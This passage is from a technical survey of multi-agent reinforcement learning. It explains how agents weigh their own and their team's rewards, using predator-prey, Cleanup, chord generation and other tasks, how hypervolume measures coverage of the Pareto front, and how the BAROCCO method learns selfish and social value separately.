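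The payoffs are also hard to compare, because a cooperative wolf's payoff counts only team captures and a competitive wolf's counts only lone captures. The matrix therefore shows how often each type achieved its own goal. An owner who wants as much prey as possible would need a different count.

A more basic problem is that the reward for a team capture doesn't measure how the partner fares. Suppose a competitive wolf is about to catch the prey and a cooperative wolf comes within three squares. The catch now counts as a team capture, which gives the cooperative wolf a reward of 0.97 and the competitive wolf nothing. A wolf that becomes more "cooperative" can therefore deprive its partner of a reward.

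Both weights apply to the wolf's own rewards, so no value of k describes the trade-off between individual and social reward. The study shows that a designer can tune how much an agent prefers joint hunting, but it does not show that the same method can balance an agent's reward against its partner's in a real dilemma. Källström and Heintz came closer to this by weighting the other agent's items, although that agent never learned or adapted.

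### One network or one run per weighting

The tunable agent trained for 80,000 episodes, or about 16,000 for each of the five Wolfpack weightings, and could also handle weights in between. Training a separate agent for each weighting would take 400,000 episodes if each needed as many as the tunable one. The tunable agent had a slightly lower capture rate than the fixed agents, so a fixed agent is still the better choice for someone who knows the right weights in advance.

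Källström and Heintz make a similar comparison. They trained each fixed agent for 10 million steps, so four weightings took 40 million. One tunable agent trained for 20 million steps gave roughly the same results. Ten million steps were enough in the item-collecting game but not always in a second game, where the agent had to fetch two items from either side of a busy road. With the most cautious weights, the agent collected an average of 1.82 items after 10 million steps and 2.00 after 20 million.

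In one setting of the road game, the fixed agent did much worse than the tunable one. The weighted penalty for a collision was no larger than the penalty for one extra step, so walking straight across was better than a long detour. The tunable agent went straight across and finished in about 14 steps, while the fixed agent often took the long way round and needed about 29. Calculated from the published averages and weights, the tunable agent's score was about −124 and the fixed agent's about −235. Källström and Heintz conclude that the fixed agent was stuck in a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. Training under other weightings, some with no penalty for walking on the road, may have helped the tunable agent avoid this.

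Separate runs have another use, because a designer can sometimes merge the trained models, as in the work on language models described later.

A preference-conditioned network trained on weighted sums still cannot select deterministic policies in concave regions of the front. Malerba and Mannion (2021) therefore tested a tunable Q-network with a wide range of non-linear utilities. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, use smoothed Chebyshev scalarisation. They prove that, under mild conditions, each preference leads to exactly one Pareto-optimal return vector, and that a small change in the preference changes this vector only slightly. The weights therefore control the trade-off much better than they do in a weighted sum. On eight single-agent tasks, their method had the best average hypervolume rank among the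 recent methods they compared.

### What hypervolume measures

Hypervolume, which Shah and Jeewa used on Deep Sea Treasure, is the most common measure of how well a set of policies covers the Pareto front. With two objectives, each outcome forms a rectangle with a fixed bad outcome called the reference point, and the hypervolume is the total area of these rectangles, counting overlaps once.

The outcomes of the prisoner's dilemma show how much the reference point matters.

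| Outcomes found | Hypervolume from (−1, −1) | Hypervolume from (−10, −10) |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 16 | 169 |
| (5, 0) and (0, 5) | 11 | 200 |
| All three | 20 | 209 |

Mutual cooperation alone scores higher than the two exploitative outcomes together with the nearer reference point, but lower with the farther one, because a distant reference point gives more credit for extremes. Finding all three outcomes scores highest with either point, but missing mutual cooperation reduces the area by 45% with the nearer point and only 4% with the farther one.

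Researchers usually report other measures as well. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines expected utility as the average performance over a range of sampled weights, and sparsity as a measure of how evenly the outcomes lie along the front, where lower is better. Sparsity can mislead by itself, because a cluster of poor outcomes also has low sparsity.

### Actor-critic methods for teams

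Most newer multi-agent methods use an actor-critic design, in which one network, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates returns and guides the actor's training. *MOMA-AC* (Callaghan, Mason and Mannion, 2025) uses this design to extend preference conditioning to teams. During training, the critic receives the weights and every agent's observations and actions, and estimates a separate return for each objective. After training, each agent acts using only the weights and its own observations. This arrangement helps with credit assignment and with the instability caused by several agents learning at once.

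Their tasks split the joints of a simulated robot among up to six agents. In HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, the objectives are speed and low effort. Callaghan and colleagues tested one version with a single critic and another that uses the lower of two critics' estimates. The table compares both with separate training runs for fixed weights. Hypervolumes are in millions, averaged over ten runs.

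| Agents controlling HalfCheetah | One network, two critics | One network, one critic | Separate runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.11 | 2.33 | 2.09 |
| 2 | 3.45 | 1.74 | 2.11 |
| 6 | 2.94 | 1.01 | 2.36 |

The two-critic version did best throughout, but the single-critic version did worse than the separate runs when there were two or six agents. A single critic tends to overestimate returns, which misleads the actor. So the advantage of one network over many runs depends on how well the underlying algorithm learns.

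The reference point in these experiments was (−1000, −1000). A robot that stands still has no speed and makes no effort, so its outcome is (0, 0) and its hypervolume is 1 million. With six agents, the single-critic version's hypervolume was therefore barely better than a motionless robot's. It also had the lowest sparsity of all the methods, which would have looked like a success if sparsity were the only measure.

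The amount of training is harder to compare. Each configuration ran for 500,000 steps, but Callaghan and colleagues don't say how many weightings the separate runs covered or how these runs shared the steps. The separate runs found only two or three undominated outcomes on average, compared with about twenty for the two-critic network.

### Team rewards and individual rewards

All the agents in these robot tasks receive the same reward vector, so no agent can gain at another's expense. Callaghan and colleagues leave mixed-motive settings to future work.

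Dixit and Tumer (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Exploration for Multi-Objective Multiagent Learning*, also use a team reward, but their agents may weight its parts differently. They train several policies with different weights, rather than one conditioned network, and keep those that contribute to undominated teams. In their main task, agents gather nectar, which takes several agents, or sap, which one agent can collect alone. Their method reached a hypervolume of 0.63, compared with 0.51 for a method based on weighted sums and 0.61 for an earlier method that selects teams by Pareto dominance. The lead over the earlier method is smaller than the variation between runs. They also claim the lowest sparsity, but two other methods in their results table have lower values.

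In *Achieving Equilibrium Under Utility Heterogeneity* (Li, Luo and colleagues, AAAI 2026), each agent has its own reward vector and private weights, which depend on what it observes. The critic learns how everyone's weights affect everyone's returns, but each agent later acts without knowing the others' weights. The method achieved the highest average utility in all nine environments but the highest hypervolume in only six, because a method can do well for the preferences that occur without covering the whole front. In Escort, for example, the method's average utility was 614, compared with 269 for a rival, but the rival's hypervolume was about twice as high.

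Li and colleagues also claim to prove that Bayesian Nash equilibrium does not apply if agents know only the probability distribution of each other's weights. This is hard to accept, because game theorists developed the concept for exactly such cases, in which players know only the probability distribution of each other's private information.

In five of the nine environments, the weights balance an agent's task against the energy it uses, so even with individual rewards they don't necessarily express concern for others. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same pair of objectives and reports hypervolume, expected utility and sparsity.

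Coverage would be harder to measure if the objectives were an agent's own reward and its partner's. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can reach (3, 3) and (5, 0) with a cooperator, which gives a hypervolume of 18 measured from (−1, −1). It can reach only (0, 5) and (1, 1) with a defector, which gives a hypervolume of 8. An agent that found every available compromise would still score less than half as much with the defector, so hypervolumes are comparable only if the partners behave the same way.

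## Predator-prey and chord generation: teams of partly selfish agents

In the robot tasks of the previous section, all the agents on a team shared the same rewards. Durugkar, Liebman and Stone (2020), in *Balancing Individual Preferences and Shared Objectives in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, found that a team can do better when each agent balances the team's reward with a preference of its own than when every agent maximises the team's reward alone.

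Their example is a musical ensemble. Each musician has a taste in how the piece should sound, while the audience judges only the joint result. In the model, agent i maximises

$$\alpha_i\,R_{\text{team}} + (1-\alpha_i)\,R_i.$$

Every agent receives the full social reward $R_{\text{team}}$, which is a score for the shared task. The individual reward $R_i$ measures how closely agent $i$ keeps to its preferred way of acting. At α = 1, only the social reward counts.

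A preference starts as a policy, such as a particular way of chasing prey. The researchers record that policy and pretrain the agent to imitate it. They then turn the recordings into a reward with GAIL, a technique in which a second network learns to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the recordings. The agent gets a higher reward when its behaviour looks more like them. Each agent then learns separately with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps.

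### When the best team outcome is stable

Durugkar and colleagues first ask when agents with preferences would stick to the outcome that is best for the team. Take a game with a single round, and suppose everyone else plays their part in the best outcome. An agent that switches to another action gains g by its own preference and costs the team l. It has no reason to switch when

$$\alpha\, l > (1-\alpha)\, g, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \alpha > \frac{g}{g+l}.$$

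With a selfish gain of 2 and a shared loss of 3, α has to be above 2/5, or 0.4. The threshold was the same in the prisoner's dilemma when the partner's payoff was the social reward, because an agent that defects on a cooperator also gains 2 while the partner loses 3. If the loss to the team were only 0.5, α would have to be above 0.8. If the agent already prefers its part in the best outcome, any positive α is enough.

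With more agents or actions, each agent has one such inequality for each alternative action. An agent's weight appears only in its own inequalities, so a designer can set the weights one at a time.

The condition always holds at α = 1 if switching hurts the team. The condition therefore shows that some selfishness does no harm, but gives no reason to expect a benefit. Durugkar and colleagues acknowledge this gap between their theory and their experiments.

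Part of the gap may arise because the condition guarantees that the best outcome is an equilibrium but doesn't rule out worse equilibria, which learners can settle on. Suppose the team gets 3 if two agents both choose A, 2 if both choose B and nothing if they differ. With fully shared reward, both choosing B is an equilibrium because neither agent can do better by switching alone. Suppose each agent also gets an individual reward of 3 for choosing A, and α is 0.5. When both choose B, an agent then scores 1 by staying and 1.5 by switching to A, so the worse equilibrium disappears.

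### Hunting prey and composing chords

In the predator-prey task, four predators chase one prey on a 10 × 10 grid whose edges wrap around. They catch it only by surrounding it on all four sides. The team gets 1 for a capture, −1 if 100 steps pass without one, and 0 at every other step. Of the four available preferences, three are hunting policies from earlier work that can catch the prey, and the fourth is to move at random.

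In the chord task, each of four agents plays one of twelve notes at every step. Only 48 of the 20,736 possible combinations are valid chords, so agents that play at random produce one every 432 steps on average. The team earns reward for valid chords and loses some for repeating a chord, inverting it or shifting it up or down. The preferences in this task are for particular sets of chords.

Durugkar and colleagues tried 23 combinations of preferences in each task under a range of weights, with eight runs for each. Weights below 1 beat fully shared reward for a variety of combinations. They then used Bayesian optimisation to search for good weights. This method fits a smooth model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next weights to try.

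| | Predator-prey | Chords |
|---|---|---|
| Trial runs in the search | 34 | 29 |
| Best weights on the team reward (α) | about 0.15, 0.09, 0.19, 0.35 | 0.98, 0.69, 0.95, 0.49 |
| Result | capture in 17.68 steps on average | over three times the score of fully shared reward |

They call the capture time more than twice as good as their strongest baseline.

It is hard to judge how selfish an α of 0.09 is, though it looks almost entirely selfish. In predator-prey, the team reward is zero until the episode ends, while the preference supplies a reward at every step. The weights might have been quite different if the researchers had scaled either reward differently.

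The size of the gains is also uncertain. The search tested each set of weights with only one training run, so the best result was probably partly luck. Durugkar and colleagues also describe the fully shared agents in this comparison as having no previous preferences. If those agents skipped the pretraining too, some of the improvement comes from starting with a policy that already worked.

These agents are selfish only in a limited sense. Each prefers a particular way of doing a shared task, but no predator gets more of the prey than another, and the musicians disagree about style rather than pay. The results therefore don't show that a team benefits when its members compete for money or food. The relative weight k doesn't apply here because no agent's objective includes another agent's individual reward.

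### Credo: weights on self, team and system

Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, studied selfishness over material payoffs. An agent's credo is a set of three weights that add up to 1. They apply to the agent's own reward, the average reward of its team and the average reward of the whole system:

$$\psi \cdot \text{own} + \phi \cdot \text{team average} + \omega \cdot \text{system average}$$

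They tested it in Cleanup, a social dilemma in which six agents share a river and an orchard. Apples grow only if the river is clean enough. Picking an apple earns a reward of 1 and cleaning earns nothing, so each agent earns more by picking apples while others clean. The six agents formed three teams of two, and all had the same credo. The researchers tried all 21 combinations of weights in steps of 0.2, with eight runs each.

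The table gives five of them. The k columns are calculated from the formula, and the division of labour comes from one run that shows the most common behaviour.

| Self, team, system | k for the teammate | k for the other four | Mean reward per agent | Division of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 230.3 | 4 clean, 2 pick |
| 0.2, 0, 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 305.5 | 2 clean, 4 pick |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 299.4 | 2 clean, 4 pick |
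| 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 0.43 | 0 | 249.8 | fewer than 2 clean full-time |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | lowest of all 21 | |

Agents that were slightly selfish earned 33% more than agents that shared everything. Sharing mainly with one teammate worked nearly as well. In both cases two agents cleaned and four picked, while the fully sharing agents had twice as many cleaners as they needed.

A self weight of 0.2 is a bigger step than it sounds, since it lowers k from 1 to 0.4. The next step, to a self weight of 0.4 with the rest on the system, gives k = 0.2. Such a coarse grid can't show where the best k lies. (Melting Pot, a suite of larger games discussed later, raises the same question about the best level of self-interest.)

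The division of labour may be less reliable than the single runs suggest. In the run with weights of 0.2 on self and 0.8 on the system, the four pickers collected about 600 apples each. That works out to an average of about 400 per agent, well above the reported average of 305.5, so other runs probably did worse.

Radke and colleagues also tried a repeated prisoner's dilemma with 25 agents in five teams. Each agent met a random partner and could see its partner's team. Cooperating lowered an agent's own reward by 1 and raised its partner's by 5. Agents that shared all their rewards learned to cooperate with everyone, which is the best possible result, so making them partly selfish could not improve it.

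Almost all the agents that shared rewards only with their team learned to cooperate with outsiders as well as teammates. This was surprising because helping a teammate raises the team's total by 4, while helping an outsider lowers it by 1, so they should have defected against outsiders. Radke and colleagues suggest that the strong positive feedback from helping teammates played a part. The loss from helping an outsider was also hard to notice, because it lowered the average reward of a five-member team by only 0.2.

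### Why some selfishness can help a team

When all six agents in Cleanup share all their rewards, they have the same objective. No agent has a selfish reason to avoid the best division of labour, so failing to find it is a learning problem, and the usual explanation is credit assignment. Radke and Tilbury (2023), in *Learning to Learn Group Alignment*, point out that as a reward-sharing group grows, someone in it earns a reward at almost every step, while each agent's share of any one reward shrinks. An agent then gets much the same reward whatever it does.

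The shrinking isn't harmful by itself, because a designer could multiply all the rewards by the size of the group. The real trouble is noise from the others. Suppose the own rewards of n agents fluctuate independently with variance σ². The objective of an agent with relative weight k then has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(1 + k^2(n-1)\right).$$

With six agents, this is 6σ² at k = 1, 1.8σ² at k = 0.4 and σ² at k = 0. The experience an agent needs to detect that an action raises its own reward grows in proportion. An agent that shares everything (k = 1) therefore needs about three times as much experience as one with k = 0.4 to learn that picking apples raises its reward.

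Unlike picking, cleaning mostly benefits other agents, who get more apples. Lowering k reduces that benefit along with the noise, and at k = 0.4 cleaning stands out from the noise about a quarter less than at k = 1. So a little selfishness makes picking easier to learn and cleaning harder. This is consistent with the shift from four cleaners to two, and may explain why more selfishness leaves too few cleaners.

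Another explanation is that full sharing produces lazy agents, which live off their teammates' work. The surplus cleaners in Cleanup got enough from the pickers' apples that they never took up picking. This explanation is closely related to the credit problem, though. A surplus cleaner that started picking would raise the total and get a sixth of the increase, but it keeps cleaning because it doesn't discover this.

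OpenAI had already used selfishness as a training aid in OpenAI Five, a team of five agents that play the video game Dota 2. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines a weight τ called team spirit, which mixes each agent's reward $\rho_i$ with the average of all five:

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar{\rho}$$

At τ = 0.5, k is only about 0.17. The developers wanted to end up with agents that optimise for τ = 1, but found that lower values of τ early in training made the updates less noisy. Each agent could then learn to fight well individually before it worked fully for the team. This observation supports the credit explanation and suggests that selfishness may be needed only early in training.

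The evidence from predator-prey is more mixed. Three of the four preferences are competent hunting policies, so they may help by giving the agents hints. But hints can't explain why an intermediate α also beat α = 1 when the preference was to move at random, although performance was worse overall. Rewarding random movement encourages exploration, which may help when the team reward is so rare. Durugkar and colleagues also checked whether preferences work by narrowing the range of policies that the agents search, and report that this was not the cause.

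Radke and colleagues did not test the credit explanation directly either, but offer it as a hypothesis. Their two games at least show that the benefit of some selfishness depends on the task. Full sharing worked in the prisoner's dilemma, where all agents had to learn the same action, but got stuck in Cleanup, where they had to split into roles. A more direct test would train agents with a self weight of 0.2 and then switch them to full sharing. If two agents kept cleaning and four kept picking, selfishness would have been useful only for learning.

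### Agents that tune their own weights

Radke and Tilbury let each agent adjust its credo during training, starting from full sharing. One policy controls whether the agent picks apples or cleans, and another changes the credo's weights in steps of 0.2 after every 96 episodes, based on the agent's recent reward. Mean reward reached about 320, compared with 264 for agents that kept sharing everything. In one run, three agents picked apples and three cleaned until one cleaner switched to picking.

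These results are preliminary, with four runs per setting. They also come from a newer version of the training software, which changed the learning curves, so the rewards can't be compared with those in the table. Radke and Tilbury describe three cleaners and three pickers as the known result of full sharing, but the original credo paper reports four cleaners and two pickers.

The sharing rule gives the two roles opposite incentives. Each agent contributes part of its reward to a common pool according to its system weight, and draws from the pool in proportion to that weight. A cleaner has nothing to contribute, so it benefits most from the highest possible weight. If four pickers earn 600 each and all six agents share everything, each agent ends up with 400. A picker that alone lowers its system weight from 1 to 0.8 gets about 434.

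If every picker did this repeatedly, the pool would empty and the cleaners would have no reason to clean. Choosing weights would then be a social dilemma itself, like the two owners' choice of k in the prisoner's dilemma. This didn't happen in the experiment, although in the run that Radke and Tilbury describe in detail, one picker drifted towards keeping slightly more for itself while its teammate, a cleaner, kept a high system weight.

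### A toy game with agent-specific weights

Some methods from 2026 learn a different weighting for each agent, but judge the weights by how well the team does. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain the idea with a game in which two agents each choose a number. An agent controls only the average of its choice, $\mu_1$ or $\mu_2$, and random noise with variance 1 is added. The team wants the first number to be 1 higher than the second and the two to add up to zero. Its expected return is

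$$J = -\tfrac{3}{2} - \tfrac{1}{4}(\mu_1-\mu_2-1)^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_1+\mu_2)^2.$$

The best choice is (1/2, −1/2), which gives −3/2. The noise alone accounts for this loss.

Each agent also has two guiding objectives, one for being close to +1 and one for being close to −1. It maximises the team return plus a weighted sum of the two. With weight α on the first and 1 − α on the second, the guiding objectives pull the agent towards 2α − 1. At equilibrium, the gap between the agents is halfway between 1, the gap that maximises the team return, and the gap between the points their guiding objectives pull them towards.

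| Weight on "close to +1" (agent 1, agent 2) | Pulls | Equilibrium | Team return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 0 | 1/4, −1/4 | −25/16 |
| 3/4, 1/4 | 1/2, −1/2 | 1/2, −1/2 | −3/2 |
| 1/4, 3/4 | −1/2, 1/2 | 0, 0 | −7/4 |

If both agents use the same weights, equal weights are best, but they pull both agents towards the same place and leave the gap too small. With the agent-specific weights in the second row, each agent's guidance points to its own place in the team's best outcome. Swapping these weights between the agents makes the result worse because the guidance then pulls each agent towards the other's place. This cancels the team's incentive to create a gap, and both agents stay at zero. The swapped weights are just as diverse, so diversity doesn't help unless the weights suit what each agent can contribute.

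Agents that followed only the team reward would also reach −3/2 in this game. The example therefore shows that agent-specific guidance can avoid the damage done by shared guidance, but not that it leads to a better outcome than no guidance. Agent-specific guidance can still make learning faster. When learning starts from zero with a step size of 0.1, the first update improves the team return by 0.09 with the agent-specific weights and by 0.0475 with the team reward alone.

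### Learned weights in larger tasks

In the full method of Wang and colleagues, each agent has a planner network that proposes weights based on the agent's current observation, and a second network that chooses actions given those weights. The planner learns from the team's reward, with a small bonus when the agents' weights differ. The action network learns from the team's reward plus a weaker signal from the guiding objectives, and a separate critic estimates each. BAROCCO, covered in the next section, likewise uses separate critics for selfish and social value.

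In a task where two agents must cover two landmarks, each agent learned to favour a different one. The team succeeded every time, compared with 80% for the best alternative. With four predators and two prey, the corresponding success rates were 96% and 91%. Each result averages only three runs. The alternatives also received the guiding rewards, with equal weights, so the comparison doesn't show how well the team reward would do alone.

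A variant for traffic at a junction had less success. It got 69.6% of cars across without a collision, compared with 68.6% for the same algorithm without learned preferences, a difference within the variation between runs. When the researchers forced the preferences of two groups of cars apart, collisions fell from 32% to 23%, but the number of cars getting through per hour also fell, from 1,674 to 1,192, and the success rate stayed at 68%.

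*Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses another way to learn the weights:

1. Estimate how much each agent contributed to each objective, by comparing the action it took with the others it might have taken while its teammates' actions stay fixed.
2. Combine these contributions using the agent's own weights, and update its policy.
3. Collect new experience and check, using weights fixed for the whole team, whether the update helped.
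4. Shift the agent's weights in the direction that would have made the update more helpful.

The experiments show how much of the gain comes from estimating each agent's contribution and how much from the learned weights. The table gives hypervolumes for four tasks, averaged over three runs.

| Task | PPO with a joint critic | Individual credit, fixed weights | Individual credit, learned weights |
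|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 1512 | 1570 | 1595 |
| Formation | 1975 | 2179 | 2196 |
| Line | 1697 | 1959 | 1966 |
| Reference | 2413 | 2567 | 2587 |

Individual credit raised the hypervolume by 4% to 15%, and learned weights added at most another 1.6%. Adding individual credit also involved changing the learning algorithm, so not all of that gain is due to credit. Still, the pattern fits the credit explanation, since agents that already know what they contributed have less to gain from weights of their own. The two objectives in these tasks are completing the task and saving energy, so no one has yet made the same comparison for weights on self and others.

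## BAROCCO: learning selfish and social value separately

Training an agent on a mixture of its own reward and the group's brings back the credit assignment problem, because much of the mixed reward may come from other agents' actions. Giving each agent an individual reward doesn't solve this, because it is still unclear how much one agent influenced the rewards of the others (*Learning Cooperative Multi-Agent Policies with Partial Reward Decoupling*, 2021).

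Ivanov, Egorov and Shpilman (2021), in *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, propose BAROCCO, a method in which an agent learns its own expected return and the group's separately. The agent mixes the two estimates only when it chooses an action or updates its policy. They give the example of a self-driving car at a crossroads. A fully cooperative car would wait there indefinitely if this reduced the average arrival time, which its passengers would not accept, while a selfish car might inconvenience or endanger others.

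### Splitting the mixed value

The starting point is the usual mixed reward,

$$r_i^{\oplus} = (1-\lambda)\,r_i + \lambda\,W(\mathbf{r}),$$

where W is a welfare function, here usually the sum of everyone's rewards, including the agent's own. With the sum, λ equals the relative weight k. The expected return then splits in the same way:

$$V_i^{\oplus} = (1-\lambda)\,V_i + \lambda\,V^{W}$$

$V_i$ is the agent's selfish value, its own expected return, and $V^{W}$ is the social value. If an agent expects 10 for itself and 30 for the group, its combined value at λ = 0.5 is 20, whether the designer mixes the rewards at every step or the two values at the end. The two methods agree only if both values are for the same policies, which is an easy condition to violate.

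The split helps because learning the social value alone is an ordinary cooperative problem, for which credit-assignment methods already exist. The split does not change which outcomes the agent prefers. Ivanov and colleagues mention that mixed rewards cannot reach concave regions of the Pareto front, but their method has the same limit when W is the sum, because it maximises the same quantity.

### QMIX and COMA

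BAROCCO takes its social component from either QMIX or COMA, existing methods that use information about the whole group during training and then let each agent act on its own observations.

In QMIX, each agent has a network that gives a value to each of its actions. A mixing network combines the values of the chosen actions into an estimate of the group's return. Training corrects this estimate using the group's reward, and the corrections pass back through the mixing network to each agent's values, so the agents learn their separate contributions.

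The mixing network's output must never fall when one agent's value rises. This ensures that if every agent picks its own highest-valued action, the estimate for the group is also as high as possible. With five agents and eight actions each, finding the best joint action then requires comparing 40 values instead of 32,768 combinations. The constraint is too restrictive when an agent's best action depends on what another does at the same moment. For example, two people who meet in a narrow corridor can pass each other if both step left or both step right, but neither can rank left and right without knowing the other's choice.

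COMA, short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradient, is an actor-critic method. Its critic estimates the group's return for every action an agent could have taken while the others' actions stay fixed. The agent's credit for its action is the estimate for that action minus the average over all its actions, weighted by how likely it was to take each:

$$A_i = Q(a_i, a_{-i}) - \sum_{a'} \pi_i(a')\,Q(a', a_{-i})$$

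Here $a_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' actions. Suppose that in Cleanup an agent cleans the river half the time and picks apples the other half. The critic predicts that the group will get 12 apples if the agent cleans and 8 if it picks. The average is 10, so cleaning gets a credit of 2 and picking gets a credit of −2. If a teammate finds 50 extra apples, both estimates rise by 50 and the credits stay the same. The method depends on the critic being accurate about actions the agent did not take.

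### The two versions of BAROCCO

The Q-learning version combines a selfish deep Q-network with QMIX:

1. For each action, the selfish network estimates the agent's own return, and QMIX estimates the agent's contribution to the group's return.
2. The agent takes the action with the highest combined value, (1 − λ) times the selfish value plus λ times the social one.
3. To update the selfish value, the algorithm finds the action with the highest *combined* value at the next step. It moves the estimate towards the reward received plus γ times the *selfish* value of that action.
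4. To update the social value, the algorithm applies W to the targets that all the agents computed in step 3 and trains QMIX towards the result.

In the actor-critic version, each agent has a selfish critic and a COMA critic. The selfish critic sees the whole state and the others' actions, as in the earlier method MADDPG. Each critic produces an advantage, a measure of how much better an action was than expected. The agent mixes the two advantages with weights 1 − λ and λ and uses the result to update its policy with PPO. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Problems with Combined Individual and Team Reward* (Sheikh and Bölöni, 2020) had also extended MADDPG to learn from both a team reward and an individual reward. On an escort task, it reports better and more stable results than a direct adaptation of MADDPG.

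The weight λ has a clearer meaning in the actor-critic version, where COMA's credits are in the same units as the rewards. QMIX guarantees only that each agent's actions are in the right order, so the size of its values is partly arbitrary. Suppose an action lowers an agent's own return by 3 and raises the group's total by 4. At λ = 0.5, the agent should take it, because −1.5 + 2 is positive. But QMIX could also represent the gain as a contribution of 2 that the mixing network doubles. The agent would then compute −1.5 + 1, which is negative, and not take the action. A given λ may therefore produce different behaviour in the two versions, or even in two training runs of the QMIX version.

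### When separate learners assume different futures

Step 3 of the Q-learning version prevents an error that separate learning can easily introduce. Suppose action A leads to a choice between (10, 0) and (0, 10), and action B gives (6, 6). The first number is the agent's own return and the second is its partner's. The agent weights each return by one half.

Suppose one learner estimates the agent's own return, another estimates the partner's, and both use ordinary Q-learning. Each learner computes its values as if later actions will maximize its own signal, so both value A at 10. The agent chooses A because its combined value is 10, compared with 6 for B. But the agent must then pick one of the two outcomes, and each has a combined value of only 5.

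| How the learners value the continuation | Own value of A | Partner's value of A | Combined value of A | Combined value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each assumes its own best continuation | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | A |
| Both assume the continuation the agent will choose | 10 or 0 | 0 or 10 | 5 | 6 | B |

More training doesn't help, because each learner's estimate that A can return 10 is already correct, but the agent can't get both returns at once. Adjusting the weights doesn't help either. With relative weight k, action B is the best choice for any k between 2/3 and 3/2, but the separate estimates add up to 10 + 10k for A and 6 + 6k for B, so the agent never chooses B. An agent trained on the mixed reward would not make this mistake, since it has only one estimate to maximise.

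Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied this problem in agents built from several learners, each with its own reward. The learners send a value for every action to an arbitrator, which takes the action with the highest sum. The agent as a whole behaves suboptimally if the learners use Q-learning, but reaches the optimal policy if they use Sarsa. Sarsa is similar to Q-learning, but it updates each estimate using the action the agent actually takes next instead of the one that looks best to the learner. The learners therefore all estimate values for the same policy, the one the arbitrator follows.

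BAROCCO follows the same principle. Its selfish learner uses the next action that maximises the combined value, even if another would be better for the agent itself. This matters even at λ = 1, when the agent ignores its selfish value in choosing actions, because BAROCCO computes the social value from all the agents' selfish values. If each agent's value assumed the continuation best for that agent, the total for A would be 20 instead of 10 and would exceed the 12 for B. The actor-critic version avoids this error because its critics estimate the returns of the policy in use instead of searching for a best action.

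### Short-term and long-term social value

Social value can be defined in two ways. The short-term definition applies the welfare function to the rewards at every step and adds up the results. The long-term definition, which BAROCCO uses, first works out each agent's expected return and then applies the welfare function once:

$$V^{W}_{\text{short}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, W(\mathbf{r}_t)\right], \qquad V^{W}_{\text{long}} = W\left(\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbf{r}_t\right]\right)$$

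The two definitions agree when W is the sum but can differ widely when it is the minimum. Ivanov and colleagues illustrate this with a controller that gives a reward of 1 to one of two agents at each of two steps. If the same agent gets both rewards, the second reward is 2 instead of 1. The table uses γ = 0.9.

| Who gets the rewards | Returns | Sum | Minimum, short-term | Minimum, long-term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
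| One agent gets both | 2.8 and 0 | 2.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Each agent gets one | 1 and 0.9 | 1.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

At each step, one agent gets nothing, so the short-term minimum is zero whatever the controller does. Raising it would require fairness at every step, while turn-taking is enough to raise the long-term minimum.

However, the long-term value counts only future rewards. Once the first agent has received its reward, the controller can bring about future returns of (2, 0) or (0, 1). The minimum is 0 in both cases, so the controller has no reason to prefer (0, 1), even though it is the second agent's turn. Welfare Q-Learning, described in the section on public goods, tracks past rewards for this reason, but BAROCCO does not.

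The definitions can also differ for the sum when agents leave the game at different times. Suppose two agents each get −1 when they die and nothing otherwise. One dies after 100 steps and the other after 200. With γ = 0.99, these penalties are worth −0.37 and −0.13 at the start. An agent trained on short-term value stops collecting rewards when it dies, so the first to die never receives the other's penalty. Its value is −0.37, while the agent that dies later has a value of −0.50. This gives an agent an incentive to die first. Under the long-term definition, both agents have a value of −0.50 and gain from keeping each other alive.

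### A prisoner's dilemma with a sacrifice

Ivanov and colleagues first tried the idea in a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player has a third action, sacrifice, that gives everything to its partner.

| First player | Second player | First player's payoff | Second player's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| defects | defects | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| defects | cooperates | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| cooperates | defects | 0 | 15 | 15 |
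| cooperates | cooperates | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| does either | sacrifices | 21 | 0 | 21 |

A fully social agent chooses sacrifice over mutual cooperation, although sacrifice raises the total by only 1 and reduces the second player's payoff to zero.

Ivanov and colleagues trained agents at eleven values of λ in steps of 0.1. Both agents defected up to 0.3 and cooperated from 0.4 to 0.8. From 0.9, the second player sacrificed itself. If the social reward is the sum of the players' rewards, the payoffs imply that cooperation should begin at λ = 0.5 and sacrifice at about 0.91. The mismatch for sacrifice is tiny, since at 0.9 cooperating scores 19 and sacrificing scores 18.9. Cooperation at 0.4 is more puzzling, because defecting should score higher there whatever the partner does, and they don't explain it.

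### Survival in Eldorado

The first of the larger environments, Eldorado, is a survival game for two agents. Each needs food and water, and both supplies fall by one unit per step. An agent can attack the other, hurting it and stealing one unit of each resource. Surviving for 1,000 steps earns a reward of 1, and dying earlier earns −1. Attacking helps an agent in the short run, but the agents survive best if they leave each other alone and coordinate their movements.

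The researchers compared BAROCCO with selfish agents, with independent learners trained on a mixed reward, and with standard QMIX and COMA trained on the short-term sum. They ran each experiment three times. They measured performance as the two agents' combined lifetime, with a maximum of 2,000 steps.

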